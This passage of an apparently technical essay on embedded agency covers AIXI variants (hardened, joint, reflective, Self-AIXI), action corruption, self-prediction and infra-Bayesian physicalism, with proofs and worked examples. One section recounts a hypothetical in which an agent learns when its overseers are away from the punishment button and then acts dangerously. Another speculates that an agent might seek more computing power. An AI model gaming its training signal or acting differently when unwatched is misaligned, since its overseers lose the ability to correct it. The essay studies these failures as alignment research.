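
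Suppose the robot earns 10 for cleaning a contaminated room. On 30% of its visits, radiation changes "clean" to "smash", and the robot breaks a valve, which costs it 20. It could instead clean a shielded room for a reliable 5. The true expected reward for entering the contaminated room is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.

A naive version of AIXI expects a reward of 10 because it plans to clean and assumes that it will, so it enters. It still goes back after 100 typical visits have earned it a total of 100, although it would have earned 500 in the shielded room.

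The next table shows what the naive agent has learned from those visits. The last column is for a modified agent that records the action it would have chosen, even if the robot did something else.

| What the robot did | Visits | Naive agent's record | Modified agent's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned the room | 70 | "Clean" earned 10 | "Clean" earned 10 |
| Smashed a valve | 30 | "Smash" cost 20 | "Clean" cost 20 |
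| Expected reward for planning to clean | | 10 | 1 |

The naive agent is wrong about what it will do next, but it has made no mistake about the world. It knows that cleaning brings a reward of 10 and smashing a penalty of 20, and it doesn't intend to smash anything. Given the actions on record, it could have predicted every reward correctly, so the bound on its prediction errors doesn't protect against this mistake.

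### Hutter's defence

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. Hutter argues that people have historically believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine, so a dualist view of oneself can't be much of a practical handicap. In a comment on Bensinger's essay, Wyeth summarised how he thinks this would work for AIXI. Just as a person writing a note can see the hand and the pen, AIXI could watch itself act through its camera and so form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

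Critics replied that pain, rather than their theory of the mind, kept human dualists safe. People who can't feel pain have blinded themselves, lost limbs to untreated sores, or jumped off roofs to impress their friends. Another commenter on Bensinger's essay said that their own children would have been maimed or killed long ago without watchful parents.

Wyeth answered that engineers can give AIXI pain too, by lowering its reward when its body is at risk. The agent can respond to this signal long before learning what it means. He thinks a sufficiently capable agent could manage without pain once it had learned to protect its hardware, though engineers would have to look after it until then.

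In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia, who defends AIXI, proposes training of this kind, in which people gradually lower AIXI's reward as it approaches a volcano or lifts an anvil. Rob replies that AIXI would learn to predict what its trainers consider dangerous, and would expect no punishment for a hazard they hadn't noticed. It might also discover that the punishments come from people near a button, and go to a cliff edge when nobody was near the button. Automatic sensors would replace the people at the button, but the designers would still have to know what the sensors should detect.

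In the radiation room, the robot's behaviour depends on that choice. If the robot feels pain only when it breaks a valve, the naive agent attributes the pain to smashing and keeps entering the room. If a radiation sensor reduces the reward by 6 whenever the robot enters, the agent expects only 4 from the contaminated room and chooses the shielded one. The sensor corrects the agent's behaviour but not its belief, and it works because the designers already knew about radiation.

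Xia also suggests harmless tampering, such as putting a magnet on a fuse so that AIXI can see its arm slow down. This could teach the agent much more, since one lesson about its hardware might carry over to dangers its designers never thought of. But the agent will learn that lesson only if it can tell when something has changed its action.

### Recalculating the past

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil for some time before they noticed that they were using different definitions of AIXI. The basic definition doesn't specify what AIXI does after an action it would never have chosen, because a working AIXI never takes one.

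The natural extension accepts the recorded actions and plans the best continuation. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller after watching a friend play a video game badly. The friend's mistakes may show how the game works, but they don't suggest that the next player's hands will slip. The naive agent treats its own smashed valves the same way, so it doesn't expect them to disrupt its future actions.

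Wyeth and Hutter's alternative ignores the recorded actions and keeps only the percepts. The agent works out what AIXI would have done at the first step, then what it would have done at the second step given that action and the first percept, and so on up to the present:

a*ₜ = π(a*₁ e₁ … a*ₜ₋₁ eₜ₋₁).

Here π is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The agent then plans as if its actions had been a*₁, a*₂, and so on. This is off-policy AIXI, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI, after the hardening of electronics against radiation.

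Hardened AIXI is the modified agent in the table. On 30 of its 100 visits to the contaminated room, it calculates that it chose "clean" but finds that it lost 20. It learns that the room is worth only 1 on average, so it moves to the shielded one. If the corruption rate is q, the contaminated room is worth 10(1 − q) − 20q, which is less than the shielded room's 5 when q is greater than 1/6. The agent leaves once its estimate of q passes that point.

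Wyeth proves a general version of this. Let μ be the true environment, and let f be the rule by which corruption turns a chosen action a into an executed action a′. The rule may involve chance and may depend on earlier percepts and executed actions. Let μ_f be the environment that receives the chosen action, applies f, and responds as μ would to the result.

The theorem states that hardened AIXI, acting in μ under corruption f, produces each sequence of percepts with exactly the same probability as ordinary AIXI acting without corruption in μ_f. Since the percepts include the rewards, the two agents also have the same expected total reward:

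V(hardened AIXI under f, in μ) = V(AIXI, in μ_f).

The proof relies on the fact that the percepts alone determine hardened AIXI's choices. Given e₁…eₜ, there is only one possible sequence of chosen actions, a*₁…a*ₜ. For each of these, f gives the probability of every action that the machine might execute instead, and μ gives the probability of the percepts that follow. The total probability of the percepts is therefore

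Σ μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a′₁…a′ₜ) · Π f(a′ᵢ | a′₁…a′ᵢ₋₁, a*ᵢ, e₁…eᵢ₋₁),

where the sum is over all sequences of executed actions and the product is over all steps up to t. By definition, this is the probability that μ_f gives to the same percepts when it receives a*₁…a*ₜ, and those are the actions that AIXI would send it. The proof doesn't work for the naive agent, whose choices also depend on the executed actions.

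Wyeth takes the theorem to mean that hardened AIXI deals optimally with any computable corruption. That is true only in the sense in which AIXI itself is optimal. The same equality holds for any deterministic policy, including a bad one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good result by itself. It lets us treat a fault in the agent as a feature of the environment. If μ and f are computable, μ_f is in AIXI's hypothesis class, and AIXI can learn about it in the usual way. Hardened AIXI also has AIXI's problems, such as a bad prior or a fatal mistake before it has learned enough.

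### From safe tampering to the anvil

To connect the theorem to the anvil, Wyeth imagines that engineers first let the agent learn about the outside world and tamper harmlessly with its processor. Through its camera, the agent sees movements that differ from those it calculates it chose. It also sees that the differences follow physical laws, since touching a particular chip with a magnet always causes the same wrong movement. A program that already simulates physics needs few extra bits to describe this corruption, so the corresponding μ_f gains weight. The same physics implies that crushing the processor would corrupt every later action and might end all reward. The agent therefore avoids the anvil without having to try it.

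The agent believes that the state of a certain machine determines whether its choices take effect in the world. This belief is enough to make it protect the machine, even though it never believes that its processor makes those choices.

The argument requires the engineers to tamper early, before they give the agent powerful motors, and to cause no lasting damage. The agent must also be able to see what it does. The theorem holds even if it can't, but the agent must then infer from the consequences of its actions that something is changing them, which may take much longer.

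The agent also needs an accurate memory. Hardened AIXI recalculates its choices from its stored percepts, so if radiation altered those percepts as well, it could reconstruct choices it never made. Bensinger raises a similar problem for training by punishment, which teaches the agent little if the tampering also makes it forget that it tampered.

The argument is also well supported only for a very good approximation of AIXI. If a weaker one received more computing power, it might recalculate its last 1,000 decisions more accurately and disagree with, say, 200 of them. Nothing interfered with those decisions, but the agent could mistake its earlier poor reasoning for corruption. It might then conclude that computing power prevents corruption and try to get more of it. Wyeth considers this possible under some approximation schemes but hasn't been able to prove it.

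Hardened AIXI can learn that it depends on a machine only by observing what happens when something interferes with its actions. Wyeth suspects that it couldn't reach this conclusion just by seeing that computers exist, though he can't think of a case where this would matter in practice. Like other Cartesian agents, it also seems unable to reason anthropically, by treating its own existence as evidence. He is unsure whether this is a practical problem or only a philosophical one. An agent that predicted its own actions could handle the radiation room without recalculating anything, because it could learn from its record that it tends to smash valves in that room.

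## Agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations

AIXI's hypotheses have to predict its percepts but not its actions, which is why both Christiano's despairing agent and the robot that keeps returning to the radiation room go wrong. An obvious fix is to treat the whole history, including actions, as one sequence and look for programs that predict all of it. Wyeth recalls convincing himself that this was a brilliant solution when he first worked with Hutter. He later found that it causes other problems, mainly because AIXI is too complex for its own hypotheses to describe.

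### Actions as evidence

Joint AIXI, the agent that Wyeth and Hutter analyse, has hypotheses that give a probability to every sequence of actions and percepts. When it considers an action a after a history h, it gives hypothesis i the weight

wᵢ(h, a) = wᵢ · νᵢ(h, a) / ξ(h, a).

Here wᵢ is the prior weight, νᵢ(h, a) is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the history followed by that action, and ξ(h, a) is the weighted sum of these probabilities over all hypotheses. The agent uses the resulting weights to predict the next percept, so its beliefs about the world depend on which action it is considering.

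This removes Christiano's error in its original form, the belief under Model 2 that the lamp would have come on whatever the agent did. In a joint hypothesis, the signal from the simulated computer is the agent's action. To predict what would follow from a 0, joint AIXI keeps only the programs in which the computer sends a 0. If these programs simulate ordinary physics, the lamp stays dark in all of them. The agent therefore expects its choice to affect the lamp, even though none of its hypotheses has an input tape.

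The repair also introduces a new kind of mistake. An agent that chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken follows evidential decision theory, whereas an agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action causes. Suppose one robot in ten has a failing battery. Robots with failing batteries ask for a recharge nine times in ten, and the others ask one time in ten. The probability that a robot's battery is failing rises to 1/2 if it asks and falls to about 1/80 if it doesn't. An evidential agent may avoid asking because that would be bad news, even though asking does the battery no harm.

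Joint AIXI also handles the radiation room no better than ordinary AIXI. It can learn from its history that it smashes a valve on 30% of its visits, but it doesn't use this knowledge when it plans. Like AIXI, it assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, so it still expects a reward of 10 from entering the room and cleaning it. To avoid this mistake, an agent has to predict its later actions and plan as if the predictions were true.

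### Learning that percepts copy actions

In the Echo environment, each reward equals the action before it. AIXI learns this quickly whatever actions it takes. In the earlier example, Echo took 3 bits to describe, so AIXI's mixture always gives the rewards in an Echo history a probability of at least 1/8, and their total surprisal is at most 3 bits.

Joint AIXI has no such guarantee, because its hypotheses can't describe Echo without also predicting the actions. One hypothesis might combine Echo with actions chosen by coin flips. It predicts every reward but loses one bit for each action, so after 100 steps it is 100 bits behind a hypothesis that predicted all the actions. That other hypothesis can have much more weight even if it will predict the next reward incorrectly.

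Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that the problem can last forever. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct reward keeps falling below a fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, each such step multiplies the total probability of the rewards by at most 0.9, so the total shrinks towards zero. No program can compute this sequence of actions, but a person watching the exchange would notice the pattern almost at once.

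They also have a positive result for a normalised version of the agent. The probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, and normalising rescales them to add up to exactly 1. For example, if the correct reward has probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1, normalising raises the probability of the correct reward to 6/7. As long as the percepts never stop, the normalised agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment in the class, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

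In Echo, joint AIXI's rescaled probability of the correct reward tends to 1, so its probability of the wrong reward must tend to zero. The recurring shortfall must therefore be missing probability. If missing probability is the agent's chance of dying, as Martin and colleagues interpret it, joint AIXI repeatedly assigns too much probability to dying before its next percept. Normalising corrects this by ruling out any end to the percepts, but that assumption is also false for a machine that can be destroyed.

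The positive result does not establish how fast the agent learns, whereas AIXI's total surprise has a fixed bound. It also covers only deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

A more basic uncertainty is whether joint AIXI would ever produce the sequences on which it fails. Both theorems let an adversary choose the actions, while a working agent chooses its own. If joint AIXI settled on outputting 1 in Echo, for example, the whole history would be easy to compute and the agent would learn to predict it. Nobody knows whether it behaves well under its own policy in more complicated environments.

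Wyeth and Hutter briefly describe a compromise that keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on how well they predict percepts. The resulting mixture always gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, so it learns Echo as reliably as AIXI does. But the agent can no longer learn about the world from its own past actions.

### Reflective oracles

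Joint AIXI has difficulties because its hypothesis class doesn't contain its own policy. Adding the policy by hand doesn't help, because the larger class changes the agent's beliefs, which can change its policy, and the new policy may be missing too. To avoid this regress, the class has to contain the best policy for an agent that uses that same class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same regress for two agents that try to predict each other.

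Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano showed in 2015 how to build such a class with a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than q?", and the program in question may consult the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly q, which avoids a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

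Reflective AIXI is AIXI with hypotheses that can consult a reflective oracle. Its policy is computable with the oracle, so its hypothesis class includes worlds that contain other agents just like it. This makes the learning problem realizable, so a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins applies: an agent that gives the true process any weight will almost surely come to predict its future correctly, as long as it keeps acting as that process describes. Some reflective oracles are also limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has an algorithm that can produce an answer at any time and improve it with more computation. No one has shown this for AIXI. They consider the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, although it still assumes unlimited computing power.

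The original reflective AIXI has an oracle but still receives its actions as free inputs, so it can believe that its outputs change nothing. To correct this belief, the agent also needs to predict its own actions, which the oracle makes possible.

### One belief or two

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced an agent of this kind, called Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). They wanted to explain why programs such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, do well by learning to predict the moves that their own search would choose. AIXI plans from scratch at every step and discards the results, whereas Self-AIXI stores them in a prediction of its own behaviour.

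Self-AIXI has one mixture over environments, which it updates on percepts, and a separate mixture over policies, which it updates on actions. For each action it could take now, it calculates

Q(h, a) = Σ ω(π | h) · w(ν | h) · Q(h, a; π, ν), summed over all policies π and environments ν,

where ω and w are the current weights and Q(h, a; π, ν) is the expected reward from taking a and then following π in ν. It takes the action with the highest total. It therefore optimises only the current step and predicts the rest. Each choice is at least as good, by its own estimate, as what it expected itself to do. As it learns to predict these improvements, its estimates improve as well. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat a comparable approximation of AIXI in three of five environments and matched it in the other two.

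Catt and colleagues did not show that the agent's own policy belongs to its class of policies. Reflective oracles supply a class that contains the agent's policy. Wyeth extends this work with self-reflective AIXI, which has a single joint mixture over actions and percepts and also plans one step ahead.

| Agent | Beliefs about its actions | Later actions in its plans | Own policy in its class |
|---|---|---|---|
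| Joint AIXI | Part of one joint belief | It assumes the best ones | No |
| Reflective AIXI | None | It assumes the best ones | Yes |
| Self-AIXI | Separate from its beliefs about the environment | It predicts them | Yes, with an oracle |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Part of one joint belief | It predicts them | Yes |

Self-reflective AIXI should handle the radiation room well. It learns that a valve often breaks after it enters, so it assigns entering the true average value of 1 and goes to the shielded room instead. It can also represent the anvil directly. In a program that simulates the robot, the actions come from the robot's processor, so crushing the processor changes every later action without any extra instructions.

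Self-reflective AIXI still assumes that it controls its current action. If a fault always swaps "clean" and "smash", it selects "clean" and the robot smashes the valve, whereas hardened AIXI would learn to select "smash". Wyeth finds this acceptable because a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants to happen, if the agent has control. That seems less satisfactory for a real robot, which needs to send whatever signal gets the room cleaned.

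It might seem that only the agent with a joint belief can learn that it is part of the world. But Wyeth observes that, with reflective oracles, the two kinds of belief agree up to a constant factor. Let ξ be the joint mixture, and let ψζ be Self-AIXI's mixture ψ over environments combined with its mixture ζ over policies. A single oracle program can compute ψζ, so ψζ is one of the hypotheses in ξ. Conversely, the percept half of ξ is one of Self-AIXI's environments and the action half is one of its policies. If specifying ψζ takes 30 bits and specifying each half of ξ takes 20, then for every history h

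2^(−30) · ψζ(h) ≤ ξ(h) ≤ 2^40 · ψζ(h).

Over its whole life, Self-AIXI's total surprise at its history is at most 40 bits more than the joint agent's would be, and the joint agent's total surprise is at most 30 bits more than Self-AIXI's. Each agent can therefore learn the other's view. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded in its environment, and if self-reflective AIXI isn't embedded, it can learn that.

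The difference in their starting points can still matter, for example if both agents watch radiation disable another robot of the same make. The joint agent can take this as evidence about its own future actions, since one program may describe both machines. To do the same, Self-AIXI needs a policy hypothesis that already links its observations to its future actions, which may start with little weight.

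### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its later actions may predict them wrongly. Wyeth illustrates this with an example from a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on one island wants to reach another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent gives itself a 40% chance of choosing to swim, jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays. Had it jumped, it would have swum, because swimming would have looked better than sinking once it was in the water, but it never finds this out because it never jumps.

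| | Agent that assumes it will choose well later | Agent that predicts its later actions | True value | Value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the radiation room | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Jumping into the water | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |

Trusting its future actions misleads the agent in the radiation room but helps it on the island. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable. To learn that something might corrupt its later choices, an agent must be able to doubt them, but then it may also doubt them without reason.

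Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but only if it is "sensible off-policy", a condition that limits how badly it would do after actions it doesn't usually take. They conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition practically assumes the conclusion. In the island example, it amounts to knowing that the agent would swim if it jumped, although it has never jumped.

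He tried to replace the condition with a more transparent one. He claimed that an agent's policy is nearly optimal if the environment is deterministic and the agent gives a high enough probability to being the kind of agent it is in that environment. He has since marked this theorem as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take. He thinks that special "cooperative" oracles might allow a repair, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated. In May 2026 it was still marked as broken, with no repair.

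The island seems to show why the theorem fails. Suppose the agent is 99.9% confident of the truth, that it is a self-reflective agent that will stay on the island, and gives the remaining 0.1% to a hypothesis in which it jumps and then sinks. When it considers jumping, it has to set aside the true hypothesis, in which it stays, and is left with only the one in which it drowns. Jumping therefore looks worthless, and the agent stays, as it was confident it would. Its high confidence in itself was only about staying, so it couldn't use that confidence to predict what it would do in the water.

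### Learning by exploration

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove a different result that doesn't need the off-policy condition. They change Self-AIXI so that it picks a random action with a small probability τ at every step. If the agent's classes contain the true environment and its own policy, the agent eventually comes within some ε of the best performance possible from its current situation. ε depends on τ because random actions reduce performance.

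Exploration works because it keeps every action reasonably likely. With two actions and τ = 0.1, the agent takes each one at least 5% of the time, so an error in its predictions about its usual behaviour can grow by a factor of at most 20 for each step it predicts along an unusual path. Over five steps the error can grow by a factor of up to 3.2 million, but the original error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, so its product with any fixed factor does too. Rewards far enough ahead hardly count, because the agent discounts them.

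The same exploration would get the agent off the island, but once in the water it would also randomly sink 5% of the time. Drowning doesn't violate the guarantee, because no policy can do better for an agent that has already drowned. If a fatal action is always available, an agent that never stops exploring will eventually take it. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard than asymptotic optimality, and cite earlier work showing that asymptotically optimal agents are certain to die.

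Kim and Lee also introduce an agent called AIQI, whose hypotheses predict only the total reward that will follow each action. AIQI has no model of the environment and no explicit model of its policy. After enough visits to the radiation room, it should value entering at about 1, because its visits have earned that on average. But its future rewards depend on its own later actions, so its hypothesis class must still contain a hypothesis that correctly predicts the results of its own policy. If AIQI takes over after a different policy has produced the history, it may also mistake that policy for its own and value each action by what that policy did next. Kim and Lee prove that it can fail to learn good behaviour from such a history even when some policy could.

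### Copies of the agent

An agent that predicts its own actions can also use its actions to predict other agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) studies this with hypotheses called universes, each of which covers the agent, its environment and any other agents. Its main example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

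A player who treats the copy's move as fixed will defect, since that earns 1 more whatever the copy does. A player may instead believe that the copy will match its move with probability p, whichever move it makes. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has an expected payoff of p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, so the player cooperates if p is above 3/4. That belief is true of an exact copy, but an agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment is slower to reach it.

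The reason is that two copies take fewer bits to describe together than separately. Suppose the agent's program takes 2,000 bits and the rest of the universe takes 50. A joint hypothesis needs the program only once, for a total of 2,050 bits. An agent with separate beliefs counts the program twice, once as its own policy and once as part of the environment, for a total of 4,050 bits. These totals limit how much each agent's history can surprise it, so the joint agent may learn 2,000 bits sooner that it is playing against itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cautions that the limits may be loose, and that two agents with very different priors can still make identical predictions.

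This is consistent with Wyeth's constant factor, which applies to whole histories. In the example with 30 and 40 bits, the two agents' predictions of a single percept after a single action could differ by a factor of up to 2^70. Experience removes such differences for the actions an agent takes. An agent that always defects may never learn what the copy would have done if the agent had cooperated, so its prediction for that case still depends on the prior.

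*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also proposes an alternative to reflective oracles, a universal predictor that can predict universes whose agents use that same predictor. With either construction, the agent's predictions of itself and of others converge to the truth along the history that occurs. Its beliefs about what would happen in other histories can remain false, as they can for Cartesian agents.

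### Actions the agent is sure it won't take

Wyeth asks what would happen if a self-reflective agent read its own source code. It would presumably become almost certain of its future decisions, and then have to evaluate actions it was almost certain not to take. It would never divide by zero, because its mixture gives every finite history some probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* guarantees the same by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", for which a single hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough. But the evaluation of an action can still be useless if the agent gives that action a very small probability.

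Suppose turning left is worth 0.5 and turning right is really worth 0.9. The agent's physical model simulates its processor, predicts that it will turn left, and gives turning right a probability of 2^(−50) to allow for a hardware fault. A second hypothesis, 30 bits longer, predicts that the agent will turn right at this step and never receive reward again. When the agent considers turning right, the second hypothesis outweighs the physical model by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. The agent therefore expects almost nothing from turning right and turns left, as the physical model predicted. Turning left refutes the second hypothesis, but a similar one about the next step can take its place.

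If the agent turned at random 1% of the time, the physical model would give turning right a probability of at least 1/200 and would outweigh the threat by about five million to one. So joint prediction removes the hypothesis that the agent's outputs change nothing. Without exploration, however, the agent can still believe that a particular output would be disastrous, and this belief can keep it from ever trying that output and learning whether the belief is true.

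### The agent's place in the universe

A hypothesis that predicts both actions and observations still needs a bridge rule, but the rule only has to specify how to get the action from the signal on the wire, just as it specifies how to get the percept from the camera. It no longer has to override the laws of physics at the motor.

The bridge rule still has to locate both the actions and the observations, and its length still affects the agent's beliefs. In the earlier example, Kappa favored the hypothesis that it was in Mu's simulation because that hypothesis had a shorter bridge rule. Predicting actions as well doesn't remove this advantage, because Mu can run Kappa's code and store the actions next to the observations. It may even increase the advantage, since the ordinary hypothesis now has to locate a second wire.

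These agents' hypotheses also don't have to describe a universe that runs their program, so the agents still start out treating a clump of dust and a robot as about equally plausible locations for themselves. Infra-Bayesian physicalism does require hypotheses to describe the running of the agent's program.

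## Physicalist hypotheses and how they locate the agent

In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, now also called formal computational realism, an agent knows its own source code. Its hypotheses describe a physical world from no particular point of view. To find itself in that world and work out what it should expect to see, the agent checks whether the world runs its code, and on which inputs.

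This only works with a definition of what it means for a physical world to run a program. Kosoy and Appel say that a world runs a program if the world would look different had the program produced a different output. For example, a calculator computes 7 × 9 because its display would look different if 7 × 9 were 42, while a rock doesn't because it would look the same. Most of their mathematics makes this idea precise.

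### Beliefs about programs and physics

A physicalist hypothesis covers both what programs output and what the physical world is like. The set Γ contains every possible computational universe, which is an assignment of an output to every program the agent considers. One might assign 63 to 7 × 9 and another 42. Most assign some wrong outputs, but an agent with limited computing power can't tell which universes do. Computational universes also assign outputs to programs that never halt, but this causes no problems because no physical event could contradict those outputs.

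The set Φ contains the possible states of the physical world, where a "state" is a whole history of that world. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis can describe tennis balls and another quantum fields.

The hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. For example, an agent that starts a long calculation on a computer doesn't know the result or which number will appear on the screen, but it knows the two will match. Such connections later let the agent tell which programs the world runs.

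Θ is a set of weight assignments instead of a single probability distribution, which is how the framework represents Knightian uncertainty. Each assignment gives non-negative weights, adding up to at most 1, to pairs (y, x) of a computational universe y and a physical state x. The set is closed and convex, and for every assignment in it, it also contains all smaller ones. The agent judges a policy by its worst case, the highest expected loss that any assignment in the set gives. (Kosoy and Appel use losses, which the agent tries to keep low, instead of rewards.)

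On AXRP, Kosoy and Filan discussed an agent that receives one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a rule that the agent could learn, while those on odd days follow a pattern outside its hypothesis class. A Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities to the odd bits, and if these are wrong, it may fail to learn the rule for the even bits too. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the rule for the even bits without constraining the odd ones. An agent inside the world needs this option because it can't hold a full description of a world larger than itself.

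### Which programs the world runs

The bridge transform turns a hypothesis Θ about pairs (y, x) into a belief about triples (y, α, x). The new element α is the set of computational universes that the physical world does not rule out. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which restates and revises the framework, explains α with the same multiplication. If every universe in α gives 63 for 7 × 9, the world has computed 7 × 9. If some give 16 and others 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer, so nobody has, for example, worked it out in their head or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

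The bridge transform Br(Θ) contains every assignment θ of weights to triples that meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y ∈ α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the assignment θₛ is in Θ, where

θₛ(y′, x) = Σ θ(y, α, x), summed over all y and α with s(y) = y′ and y′ ∈ α.

The function s replaces program outputs with others. The sum discards every case in which the new outputs contradict what the physical world has settled, then drops α. The hypothesis must allow whatever remains. This means the outputs can vary freely within α while the physical world stays the same.

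The simplest case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp. The agent has no idea what the program outputs, but it knows how likely the lamp is to be lit for each output.

| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the output is 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Probability if the output is 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of their differences:

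½ · (|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5.

Kosoy and Appel call the program unrealized when α contains both outputs. They prove that the highest probability of this is 1 minus the total variation distance, so here it is also 0.5.

The limit follows from the condition on s. Let U(lit) be the total weight of the triples in which the program is unrealized and the lamp is lit. If s changes every output to 0, all of this weight moves to output 0, where the hypothesis allows at most 0.8 for a lit lamp. If s changes every output to 1, the hypothesis allows at most 0.3. U(lit) is therefore at most 0.3. By the same argument, U(dark) is at most 0.2, so the total is at most 0.5. The lamp can therefore behave the same way whatever the output for at most half of the probability, and it reveals the output for the rest.

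If the two distributions are identical, their distance is 0 and the program can be unrealized with probability 1. If the lamp is always lit for 0 and always dark for 1, the distance is 1 and the world certainly runs the program.

These figures are only upper limits on the probability that the program is unrealized. Even when the distributions are identical, the transform also contains assignments in which the program certainly runs, because a more detailed description of the world might show that it does. In the radiation room, the robot's program chooses "clean", but radiation turns this into "smash" 30% of the time. Suppose "smash" always goes through unchanged and the hypothesis describes only what the robot's arm does. The total variation distance between the two choices is then 0.7, so the program could be unrealized with probability up to 0.3. If the hypothesis also describes the processor's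 memory before the radiation strikes, it always shows the choice, and this limit falls to zero. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding such detail never removes a computation that the coarser description showed to be running.

### Why a single probability distribution fails

Suppose the lamp is lit with probability 0.8 whatever the program outputs, and a Bayesian agent gives each output a probability of 1/2. Its hypothesis is a single distribution, which gives the combination of output 0 and a lit lamp a weight of 0.4. Suppose also that the program is unrealized with probability 1. Changing every output to 0 would then raise that weight to 0.8, twice what the hypothesis allows. Only assignments in which the program runs can keep the full weight of 1, so the transform treats the program as running even though the lamp doesn't depend on it.

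Knightian uncertainty about the output removes the problem. The hypothesis then includes a distribution in which the output is certainly 0 and the lamp is lit with probability 0.8, so the change is allowed.

A single distribution also distorts the agent's choices. To evaluate an action, a physicalist agent keeps only the part of its belief in which its program outputs that action. If a Bayesian agent is 99.9% sure that it will turn left, the part in which it turns right has a total weight of 0.001. The expected loss of turning right is then at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent favors the action it considers least likely. Dividing by 0.001 would correct this, but the agent would again be relying on its beliefs about a rare event, as the self-predicting agents did when they went wrong. If the agent instead has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own choice, it can suppose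 either turn, and the part of its belief that it keeps still has a total weight of 1.

### How the agent finds itself

The agent's source code is a program G that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. For each history h, G(h) is therefore one of the programs whose outputs the computational universes specify. A program can access its own source code through a standard technique called quining.

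Kosoy explained the search to Filan using the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent checks whether the physical world would be different if G, given a red room, chose to raise its right hand instead of its left. If so, the hypothesis implies that the world runs G on a red room, and the agent should expect to see one. The agent doesn't expect to be a clump of dust, because the dust drifts the same way whichever hand G chooses.

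A world may run G on both a red room and a green room, which gives two copies of the agent with different experiences. But the framework doesn't count how many copies share the same history, so a hypothesis with ten identical copies has no more influence on the agent than the same hypothesis with one. Kosoy defended this on AXRP by imagining two servers that run the same AI in separate rooms. They look like two copies, and perhaps still do if they are side by side. But a single computer might also calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, or have thicker wires, and she sees no clear point at which two copies become one.

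### Supposing that the program chooses otherwise

The agent evaluates a policy π by supposing that G follows it. In Christiano's Model 2, the simulated computer sent the same signal to the lamp whatever action the agent considered. In a physicalist hypothesis, that signal depends on what G outputs. If the agent supposes that G outputs 0, it also supposes that the wire carries a 0 and the lamp stays dark. So if the hypothesis correctly links G to the computer in the box, the agent can't come to believe that its outputs change nothing in the way Christiano described.

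The choice also applies everywhere else the world runs G on the same history. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy with the same inputs, the agent compares the outcome where both players cooperate to the one where both defect, and cooperates. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes this as functional decision theory.

But the agent shouldn't take responsibility for everything its code might do anywhere. Someone could run G on a history that never happened, complete with false memories. If the agent had to allow for this, it could never trust its memory or learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore consider a history h real only if the world also ran G on every earlier part of h and G chose the actions that h records. They require G(h) = π(h) only for real histories. They also exclude histories in which the computer that the agent uses to run other programs has returned a wrong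 answer.

Sleep causes no trouble, since the history continues when the agent wakes up, but a fault in the agent's actions might. If the robot in the radiation room records "smash" when G chose "clean", its later history no longer counts as real, and the agent stops treating what it does there as its own choice. To avoid this, the robot would have to record the action G chose, much as hardened AIXI reconstructs it. Kosoy and Appel call their definition tentative. The one result they give in support is that the definition depends only on what π does in situations that could arise if the agent followed π.

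The loss of a policy is then

L(π) = max over θ of Σ θ(y, α) · L(y, α), summed over all y and α.

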